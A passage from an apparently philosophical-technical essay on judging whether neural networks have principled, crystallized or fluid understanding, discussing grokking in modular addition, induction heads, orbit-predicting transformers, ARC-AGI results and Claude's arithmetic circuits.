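The coherence test is also harder to interpret than it looked. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes gave the same, correct intersection. The model failed later, when the continuations led into the kinds of rides on which it loses track of its location. A judge who sees incoherent outputs therefore needs to check whether the representation is incoherent too. Beckmann and colleagues suggest asking separately whether a model represents its surroundings, keeps track of where it is, and uses both to choose its moves.

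Their repair was only partly successful. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of its position seems to explain only some of the model's failures on detours.

The other taxi models do not have as good a map. In the model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues had reported that a probe found the right intersection 91% of the time in their shortest-route model, but that figure is an average over positions in rides, so intersections that taxis often pass count for more. The shortest-route model thus had a much poorer map than the random-walk model, even though it was very good at finding shortest paths. The kind of route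 may not be the whole reason, since the random-walk model also learned from far more rides (91 million, compared with 2.9 million).

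## Judging principled understanding from the rule a model computes

Researchers can decode the current board from Othello-GPT's activations without knowing how the network computes it. The network might apply one rule for flipping discs to every move, or it might have learned thousands of separate responses to particular arrangements. Either could track the board correctly in familiar positions, but only the rule would count as principled understanding of how discs flip.

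Four criteria help to tell a rule from a collection of cases:

1. One procedure produces the answers for the whole class of cases.
2. The network uses that procedure in place of stored answers.
3. The procedure gives correct answers for inputs that were not in the training data.
4. Researchers have found the procedure by taking the network apart, and have confirmed by ablation that the answers depend on it.

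The first three criteria define principled understanding. The fourth concerns the evidence for it, because a network could compute a rule that nobody has found.

Ablating (disabling) the supposed circuit should destroy the ability, and ablating everything else should leave it intact. The researcher also needs a control, because damage to any large part of a network may make it perform worse. She can disable an equal number of other parts and check that this does much less harm.

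### The induction head

One of the simplest circuits in language models, the induction head, completes patterns that have already occurred in the text. Suppose an article mentions Michael Jordan, and the word "Michael" comes up again later. Beckmann and Queloz describe how two attention heads, which are units that each move a particular kind of information between tokens, make "Jordan" the likely next word:

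1. When the model first processes "Jordan", a head in an early layer copies information from the token just before it. This marks "Jordan" as coming after "Michael".
2. When the model reaches the second "Michael", a head in a later layer searches for a token with that mark. It finds "Jordan" and copies it forward as a prediction.

This procedure works equally well for "Michael Jordan", "Marie Curie" or a string of random tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that such heads can therefore work on text unlike the training data, as long as the early part of the text is representative of the rest.

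Training produces induction heads without anyone designing them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that training could change the weights of a simplified transformer along only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these accounted for the appearance of the induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grew with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadrupled it.

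*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an ablation with the right kind of control. The researchers set the output of every induction head to zero while language models predicted artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. As a control, the researchers disabled the same number of randomly chosen other heads, which made little or no difference.

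The induction head does well on all four criteria, yet Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding, because it doesn't connect any facts. If an article misprints a name as "Marie Cury", the head makes "Cury" more likely the next time "Marie" appears. The head does seem to have found a rule if the target is repetition in text, but that target is very narrow. A person who understands why certain facts hold can say something about cases where the text is wrong, and copying gives no basis for that. So the four criteria should also require that the procedure capture what makes the answers correct.

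### Training a network to add modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a circuit that meets this stricter standard. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The model received three tokens, a, b and "=", and had to produce the sum. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

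The network soon memorised the answers to all the training sums but got most of the unseen sums wrong. Thousands of further passes through the training sums brought no visible improvement. Then, after around 10,000 passes, accuracy on the unseen sums rose to almost 100%.

Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking, after a word the novelist Robert Heinlein invented for an alien form of deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

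Grokking depended on weight decay, a penalty that grows with the square of each weight and so pushes the weights towards zero. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to grok, and without it or some similar pressure they never did. A plausible reason is that memorising adds to the penalty with every sum stored, while a rule incurs the same penalty however many sums it covers. Once the training answers are right, the network can reduce its total penalty only by producing them with smaller weights. The amount of data also mattered. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough of the sums, performance on training and unseen sums improved together.

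### How the circuit adds 55 and 71

The network turns addition into rotation, as on a clock face with 113 marks instead of 12. The number 55 is a turn of 55/113 of the circle, or 175.2 degrees, and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. This matches ordinary arithmetic, since 55 + 71 = 126 and 126 − 113 = 13. A full turn of the circle is equivalent to subtracting 113, so the method needs no separate subtraction step.

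The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a circle of radius 1. If w is the angle between neighbouring marks, two standard identities give the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 55 and 71, the first line is (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) ≈ 0.75 and the second is about 0.66, which are the coordinates of 13. The attention heads and the multi-layer perceptron together carry out the multiplications.

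The last step compares this position with every candidate answer c from 0 to 112. The network also uses faster circles, on which each number turns k times as far, and k is called the frequency. At frequency k, candidate c scores

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The correct answer always scores 1, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

A single circle would barely separate the correct answer from its neighbours. At k = 1, the neighbour 14 scores 0.998, only 0.002 less than 13. The network turns scores into probabilities, so it would need very large weights to get a confident answer from that gap, and weight decay penalises large weights.

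The network that Nanda and colleagues examined in most detail used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 44.6 degrees, so 13 and 14 are well apart. But eight such steps make almost exactly a full turn, which brings 21 very close to 13. The other frequencies separate 13 from 21, because their near-ties fall in different places:

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
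|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The closest rivals are now 29 and 110, which both score 2.59. The gap between the right answer and the runner-up has grown from 0.002 to 2.41. (These totals give each frequency equal weight. The trained network weights them somewhat differently.)

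### Evidence that the network uses this method

Nanda and colleagues looked inside the network for its method, because a correct answer to 55 + 71 doesn't show that it uses rotations. The vectors that the network assigns to the 113 numbers could have mixed all 56 available frequencies, but only six were significantly present, and the later parts of the network used only five. Of the 512 neurons in the multi-layer perceptron, 433 closely followed a pattern with a single frequency. The final step depended on ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

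They then tested the explanation by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the components for the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so what they had discarded was mostly noise. When they instead removed only the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of ln 113, or about 4.73, that a network would have if it gave all 113 answers equal probability.

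This is unusually complete evidence. The description leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained, but replacing the real scores with its predictions lowered the loss. Similar networks with other prime moduli and more layers gave broadly consistent results.

Other kinds of arithmetic are harder to analyse. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that an exact account may not be possible for many modular operations, because not all of them have a known formula to look for. Researchers find rules most easily where they already have the mathematics to recognise them, which biases what we know. If they find no rule, the network may have memorised its answers, or it may use a rule that nobody has thought of.

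### From memorised sums to a rule

Once they knew what the finished circuit looked like, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them. Training fell into three phases:

1. Memorisation, up to about pass 1,400. The network learned the training answers without using the five frequencies.
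2. Circuit formation, from about 1,400 to 9,400. Removing the frequencies did more and more damage, although the network's ordinary performance hardly changed on either set of sums.
3. Cleanup, from about 9,400 to 14,000. Weight decay removed the memorised answers, and performance on unseen sums suddenly improved.

The jump in accuracy therefore came after the network had formed the rule. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the same approach to other mathematical operations, attributes the delay to interference from the memorised answers. On unseen sums, these answers drowned out the general method until weight decay weakened them.

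Late in circuit formation, this network still failed on new sums, so a judge who tested it then might have concluded that it had only memorised answers. The judge would have been right that it lacked functional understanding, but would have missed the procedure it had already learned. The network also clearly failed the second criterion at that stage, because it had a rule but still relied on stored answers.

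### Unification, compression and truth

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the finished circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, which is understanding why something is so. One condition is unification. Michael Friedman holds that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher holds that it does so by using the same pattern of argument to derive many conclusions. The circuit fits Kitcher's version especially well because it derives 12,769 results from one pattern by putting in different numbers.

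Another condition is compression. According to Daniel Wilkenfeld, one person understands something better than another if they can produce more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. It's less obvious that the network meets this condition. The dimensions that Nanda and colleagues report imply about 226,000 weights, nearly eighteen times the 12,769 answers in a complete table.

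The compression is in what the weights do. Ten directions carry almost everything that matters to the answer, and a few lines of trigonometry describe how they do it. Beckmann and Queloz cite work in which measures of a network's complexity, such as the length of its shortest adequate description, typically fall when it groks. The number of weights is fixed before training, so it can't show whether the network has memorised. A judge should therefore ask how short a description reproduces the network's behaviour.

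Philosophers also commonly require the connections that someone grasps to be true. The trigonometric identities are true, and they give the right result for every sum, including those the network was not trained on. EQUATION, the imaginary program for falling objects, meets this requirement less well because its formula ignores air resistance.

These points make a good case that the circuit captures the structure of modular addition, but they don't show that it meets every condition for explanatory understanding. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart condenses the philosophical accounts into a list of conditions. An agent must have a largely correct explanation, accept it, and be able to draw inferences with it, and should have some justification for accepting it. Beisbart asks only whether people can gain understanding from neural networks, but his list is also useful for asking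 whether the networks themselves have any.

The modular-addition network does well on correctness and can apply its method to new sums, but nothing in it obviously corresponds to accepting an explanation. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the circuit meets criteria linked to justification, because it has wide scope, the network uses it consistently, and weight decay favours simplicity. Those are good reasons for a researcher to trust the circuit, but it's much less clear that the network itself has those reasons.

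### Circuits in large language models

A model that can write essays has far more parts than a network that only adds, and those parts overlap, but researchers have still found circuits in such models. Beckmann and Queloz list several from 2023, including one that compares the size of numbers and one that identifies who receives something. A model needs the second kind of circuit to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

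In 2025, researchers at Anthropic developed ways to extract circuits automatically for a given prompt. They used these methods to study how Claude models recognise people and places, plan the structure of a poem, suggest a medical diagnosis and refuse an unsafe request.

The closest parallel to modular addition is the circuit Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines. Many texts have a fixed width, so a model that predicts them has to predict where each line ends. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents both the number of characters in the current line and the length of lines in the text. Its attention heads rotate one representation relative to the other, which lets the model detect when the end of the line is near. As in the smaller network, a geometric operation performs the arithmetic. Large models also use several periodic signals for ordinary addition.

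The line-breaking circuit is a good candidate for principled understanding of a modest target. Comparing the count with the width works for any text, whereas stored examples would be of little use because the next line is nearly always new. The evidence is weaker for circuits that researchers have traced on only one prompt, because such a trace shows only how the model handled that prompt. To meet the first criterion, a researcher would have to show that the same circuit handles the rest of the class, as Nanda and colleagues could do by running all 12,769 sums.

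### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict unseen cases extremely well without having the rule that scientists hoped it would find. The history of astronomy provides a test. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force

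F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. For systems it had never seen, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

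They reasoned that a network that relied on Newton's mechanics should easily learn to predict forces, because force follows directly from mass and distance. So they trained it a little further, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in orbits from our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three didn't include distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

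Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had task-specific rules of thumb. That fits the results, but their method tests what a network readily learns next, not what it already represents. They also used the method to test a transformer trained on Othello, with new tasks that depended on the board. The transformer did no better than an untrained network at giving the same answer for games that led to the same board, and did worse at giving different answers for different boards. Yet when other researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to suit the new position. A network can therefore represent something and use it for the original task but fail to apply it to a new one.

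Even so, the failure counts against principled understanding. People value a principle largely because they can apply it beyond the problem they learned it from, and the orbit network couldn't do this with forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the network for an explanation. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than any others. After training, the researchers could recover the coordinates from the tokens' vectors only roughly. A network with a poor representation of position can't reliably calculate the distances it needs to apply Newton's law.

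They then trained new transformers on simpler data, with a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. These transformers received the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some random noise added to make the networks more robust. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. When they could use 100, a linear probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When they could use only two, the probe scored 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

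Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's laws. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet is at (1, 0), was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier, and accelerates towards the sun at a rate of 1. With a step of 0.2, its next position is (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is the correct point on a circular orbit. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse reliably, so a network that can use only two does better by calculating the force. A network with 100 positions can fit the ellipse and continue it, which gave more accurate predictions.

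The second kind of network does have a principle, because Kepler's ellipse is a compact rule that holds for every orbit in the simplified data. If the probes correctly identify what the network uses, it has principled understanding of the shape of orbits but not of gravity. The difference would show if a passing star pulled the planet off its old ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would handle such unfamiliar cases better.

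The Newtonian result calls for caution for two reasons. The probes show that force can be read from the activations, but nobody edited the represented force to see whether the predictions changed. The researchers also chose a limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, so they supplied an important part of the discovery.

### The calculator objection

Computing a rule doesn't seem to be enough for understanding in a network, since a pocket calculator also computes a rule and hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. The calculator adds correctly, including sums nobody has typed into it, using one compact procedure that reflects what makes the answers correct. An engineer can find this procedure by taking the calculator apart and confirm it by disabling components.

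One natural reply is that the modular-addition network found the rule on its own. The calculator's designers understood addition and built the procedure in, much as the programmers of Block's machine thought of all its clever remarks beforehand. Nobody gave the network any trigonometry, and Nanda and colleagues had to work hard to find out what it was doing.

The difference is in the systems' histories. Suppose an engineer copies the trained weights into a second network by hand. The copy gives the same answers by the same steps, although it never discovered anything. To say that the original understands modular addition and the copy doesn't, one must hold that understanding depends on a system's past. Some philosophers do require a certain causal history, but anyone who judges by present structure or ability has to treat the two networks alike.

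It's also unclear whether the network should get the credit for finding the rule. The training algorithm changed the weights, and the researchers chose the weight decay without which the rule wouldn't have appeared. After training, the frozen network only applies the rule, as the calculator does. So the reply is a good argument against the claim that learning from examples can produce only memorised cases and surface statistics, but it is weak evidence that the finished network grasps the rule.

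Another option is to accept that the calculator has principled understanding of addition, since it meets the definition, which doesn't require experience or explanation. Because understanding comes in degrees, one could add that the calculator has very little of it. This position is consistent, and it stops us from holding networks to a standard invented to exclude calculators. However, the term then means less than most people would expect, and any claim that a network has principled understanding of addition has to come with that warning.

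The network lacks some of the abilities of a person who understands modular addition. Hills's six abilities include following an explanation, giving one in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Beckmann and Queloz cite the network's success on unseen sums as the kind of inferential ability that goes with grasping, but this corresponds at most to handling similar cases. The network accepts only two numbers and an equals sign, so it can't follow an explanation or give one.

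The network also can't answer a simple "what if" question, such as what 55 + 71 would be if the modulus were 127 instead of 113. A person who understands the method sees that the sum no longer goes all the way round the circle, so the answer is 126. The network has no way to take this question as input, and no token for 126. A calculator that lets the user choose the modulus could answer it, so in this respect the calculator's procedure is more general, even though people had to design it.

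The network doesn't have much conceptual understanding of numbers either, since it receives each number in only one form. It has never had to recognise that "seven", "7" and the number of days in a week are the same number. Like EQUATION, it has a rule without most of the concepts that a person would associate with that rule.

A calculator's user has to notice that a restaurant bill calls for addition and know what the total means. A large language model can take a description of the bill in ordinary words, select addition, and explain the result. If it uses the same addition circuit for bills, ages and distances, the rule is part of a much wider set of connections than in a calculator, and the comparison between the two is much weaker.

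A model might calculate with one mechanism and explain its calculations with another, unconnected one, so researchers have to test whether the two are linked. A researcher could disable the circuit that does addition and check whether the model then fails at word problems as well as bare sums. She could also change the circuit so that it gives a particular wrong total, then ask the model to explain its working. If the explanation describes the usual textbook method and doesn't reflect the change, the model can state the rule and compute it, but its statement doesn't come from the computation.

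## Testing whether a model can find a new rule while it answers

The modular-addition network works out 55 + 71 with a rule that training built into its weights. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person already has, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something unfamiliar. We can divide understanding the same way. A model shows crystallized understanding when it uses a rule it learned in training, and fluid understanding when it finds a new rule while answering.

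Researchers can establish crystallized understanding by finding the rule in a model's weights, but this doesn't show whether the model could find another rule. The weights stay fixed while a model answers, so a rule it finds then can exist only in its activations or in text it writes for itself. To test for fluid understanding, a judge has to give the model a problem whose rule it hasn't encountered before.

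### Puzzles with an unstated rule

The best-known test of this kind is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 and which is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as digits, one for each colour. This small example follows the rule of a real task:

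```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test

0 0 5     3 3 3       5 0 0     2 2 2       0 5 0     ? ? ?
0 5 0  →  4 4 4       0 0 5  →  3 3 3       0 0 5  →  ? ? ?
5 0 0     2 2 2       0 0 5     3 3 3       0 5 0     ? ? ?
```

The position of the 5 determines the colour of the whole row: 2 if it is on the left, 4 in the middle and 3 on the right. So the answer is a row of 4s, a row of 3s and another row of 4s. Other tasks have different rules, so knowing this one helps little with them.

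ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps this format but has harder tasks, many of which combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all of the games. It tried them on about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions people needed for each level.

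### From 3% to 99.9%

Language models used to do badly on such tasks. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) cites results on ConceptARC, 480 tasks in the same style, meant to be easy. People got 91% right and GPT-4 got 25%. For the original ARC, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of the hidden tasks. An early version of OpenAI's o3 then solved 76% of a different hidden set at low reasoning effort and 88% at high effort.

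Language models can now do the tasks in ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the best model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.50%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

The two Astra scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 62.7% on it at its highest reasoning effort. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. Astra scored 99.9% on it at high effort, and 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from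 a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness and so should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that similar changes had a large effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the gap in scores seems to come mostly from memory. A person who forgot the game after every move and had only brief notes would also do worse, even if they were just as good at spotting rules. The higher score is therefore probably the better guide to whether Astra can find the rules of a game, provided that the claim is about Astra together with the harness that produced that score.

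With the Provider Adapter, at its highest effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out how a game behaves, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people. In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.

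### Right answers and right rules

Because a solver can give the right answer for the wrong reason, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule behind each ConceptARC task in words as well as produce the answer grid. Members of the team then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations through some unintended pattern, and those that didn't fit the demonstrations. In over 90% of the cases they checked, the answer grid followed from the stated rule, so the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models reached their answers.

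In one task, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often and return the one with the second-smallest number, or, if only one colour qualified, to return that. This rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer to the test. But on a row such as 4 4 4 1 1, the middle colour is 4 and Claude's rule gives 1.

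When the models received the grids as digits and could run Python code, o3 got 75.6% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people on their first attempt. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain, because for about 19% of people's right answers the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. People also saw pictures rather than digits, and might have used some of the same shortcuts if they had seen digits.

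When the models saw pictures, the pattern reversed. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, and Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% but produced the right grid for only 5.8%. Among other errors, the models often misjudged the size of the grid. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate a model's grasp of the intended ideas with one kind of input and underestimate it with another.

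However, a model that finds an unintended rule has still found a rule. In a task that required removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini sorted the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. The test's designers meant those numbers as arbitrary labels, but the task didn't indicate this, and Gemini's rule fitted every demonstration. This result counts against saying that Gemini understood the task as intended, but it is much weaker evidence that Gemini can't find new rules.

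### Five more uses of one rule

Someone who has grasped a rule can usually do more with it than produce one answer. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the potemkin study by Mancoridis and colleagues to ARC. After seeing a task's demonstrations, a model had to write a program that carries out the rule, judge which new pairs of grids follow it, make up a pair that follows it, fix a pair that breaks it, and find a possible input for a given output.

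Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, gave the right answer grid on 63 to 89% of the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, but passed all five further tests on only 21 to 58%. On 50 newly written tasks, they passed all five tests on 1 to 8%.

Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, because a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers also don't report how people do on the five further tests, though they kept a new task only if a colleague who hadn't written it could produce the right answer grid.

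They also report that models often contradict a rule they have written down correctly. On the public tasks, when a model's program was right and its response on another test was wrong, the two agreed in only about 21% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, since a wrong response will nearly always disagree with a correct program. Each test took place in a new conversation, so the model had to find the rule again. It may have found the rule in one conversation and missed it in the next, rather than having the rule and failing to apply it. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but it passed them in both runs on only 146 tasks.

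Crystallized understanding should mostly carry over to a new conversation, because the rule is in the weights, but a fluid rule lasts only as long as the conversation in which the model finds it. To test whether a model can use a fluid rule flexibly, a judge should therefore give it all five tests in the same conversation. The judge should also run separate conversations to see how reliably the model finds the rule.

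### How a model can hold a rule it has just found

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama3-70B, an open language model, while it worked out a very simple rule. They gave it two complete examples and the start of a third, such as:

```
cat sun cat
pen leaf pen
box tree ?
```

The answer is "box", because the last word repeats the first (a pattern they call ABA). In other prompts the last word repeated the second (ABB). The model was right 95% of the time. The words were random, so it couldn't rely on which words usually go together. An ordinary induction head wouldn't be enough either, because "tree" hasn't appeared before. Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that do the work:

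1. Symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example and mark the last one as playing role A or role B.
2. Symbolic induction heads use those marks to predict which role comes next.
3. Retrieval heads find the word that plays this role in the unfinished example and make it the likely answer.

To check that the marks stand for roles rather than words, the researchers used two prompts with the same correct answer, "box". The first used "cat sun cat" and ended with "box tree", while the second used "sun cat cat" and ended with "tree box". When they copied activations from the second prompt into the first, the model shifted towards "tree", which is what the ABB rule gives for "box tree". The model couldn't have copied that answer from the second prompt, so the activations must have carried the role. Disabling the most important heads in each group quickly reduced the probability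 of the right answer to zero, whereas disabling the least important heads in the same layers did so only when almost all of them were disabled.

Training produced the three groups of heads. Only the finding that this prompt follows ABA, which exists in the activations, is new. So fluid understanding, at least here, depends on a crystallized procedure for finding rules. It's debatable how new the rule is, though, since Llama3-70B must have seen many repeating patterns in training. The experiment shows a model recognising which of two simple patterns applies, which is much simpler than working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The marks are also imperfect, because they still contain some information about the particular words.

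There is less internal evidence for ARC-style tasks. *ConceptARC at Scale* compared the activations of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the demonstrations for different tasks. Tasks that required the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to have similar activations. A task's activations were closer to those of a task with the same operation than to those of a task with a different operation 73.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. This figure barely fell when the tasks being compared looked alike. However, nobody has changed these activations to see whether the model uses them.

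### Fluid understanding or a great deal of practice

The case that Astra has fluid understanding is fairly strong. ARC Prize tested it on games that aren't public and gave it no instructions. Astra's notes described how each game worked, and it needed so few actions that it can't have been trying moves at random.

A sceptic can reply that the models have had a lot of practice. Beger, Yi and Mitchell note that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were reportedly trained on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and that other leading models probably were too. A model that has seen hundreds of puzzles and games may have learned a stock of likely rules and only need to choose among them. It could also search through many candidate rules in its reasoning without making a move, so a low number of actions doesn't rule out a long search. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games have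 fixed mechanics and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

A model that relies on practice or search can still have fluid understanding. People who are good at puzzles have practised too, and trying out candidate rules is one way to find the right one. It matters whether practice taught the model particular rules or a way of finding rules. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) shows that practice can do either. Li and Webb trained small networks on ABA and ABB patterns in which each token always played the same role, then swapped the roles. Networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well before the swap but failed after it, because they had learned which tokens went with which role. Networks with larger vocabularies still succeeded. Training on more varied patterns also helped. In networks trained with 100 tokens and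 no fixed roles, the researchers tested whether changing the internal representation of the role would switch the answer to the one the other rule gives. It did so in 5% of cases after training on two patterns and in 95% after training on ten.

If the test resembles the training, a high score doesn't show which of the two outcomes occurred. *ConceptARC at Scale* trained a network with only 18 million weights on the demonstrations of 1,600 tasks, then tested it on new grids for the same tasks. With 24 demonstrations per task, the network got 77.4% right, more than any of the language models, which had seen only three per task. But it had learned the rules during training, by changing its weights, so its success was crystallized.

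Changing the symbols is a better test, because a model that has found the rule should be able to apply it whichever symbols stand for the colours. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC grids with signs such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2, averaged over two runs. The model kept most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, but some of its original success seems to have depended on familiarity with the digits. Some of the drop may also have come from the signs being harder for the model to read.

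Judges can also limit how much a model reasons before each move. If its score hardly changes, a long search doesn't explain its success. Astra's 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" suggests that it didn't need a long search, although a well-practised skill would also produce quick success. Changing a rule mid-game would reveal more, for example by making the control that used to move a piece left move it right. A model that relies on a stock of familiar games may persist with the old rule, while one that is working out how this game behaves should notice that its prediction failed and revise the rule.

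The most direct test would combine these methods with an intervention. A researcher would find where a model represents the rule it has just worked out, change that representation to encode a different rule, and then ask the model for all five uses from *PotARCin* in the same conversation. If the model were relying on that one representation, its program, judgments and made-up examples should all switch to the new rule.

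## Reaching a verdict when a model mixes understanding with shortcuts

An intervention on one representation gives a clear result only if the model's answer depends on that representation. Large models often use several mechanisms at once for the same task. Some may amount to understanding and others may be shortcuts, so a judge needs a way to decide which claims the mixture supports.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

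Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completes "36+59=". The model answers immediately, without writing any working, and two paths contribute to the answer in parallel:

- The size path estimates the sum. Features that register the numbers only roughly, as about 36 and about 60, activate a feature for sums near 92.
- The last-digit path ignores size. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

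The model answers 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. Beckmann and Queloz mention another path, which gives the last two digits of the sum.

The last-digit path is exact. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, so the same feature for the pair 6 and 9 works for 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and 86 + 9. A table of 100 digit pairs gives the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The method children learn at school relies on the same table.

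The size path replaces carrying with an estimate, which can be imprecise because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. Roughly speaking, the model gets the right answer if its estimate is off by less than 5. If it had estimated 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is ten too low.

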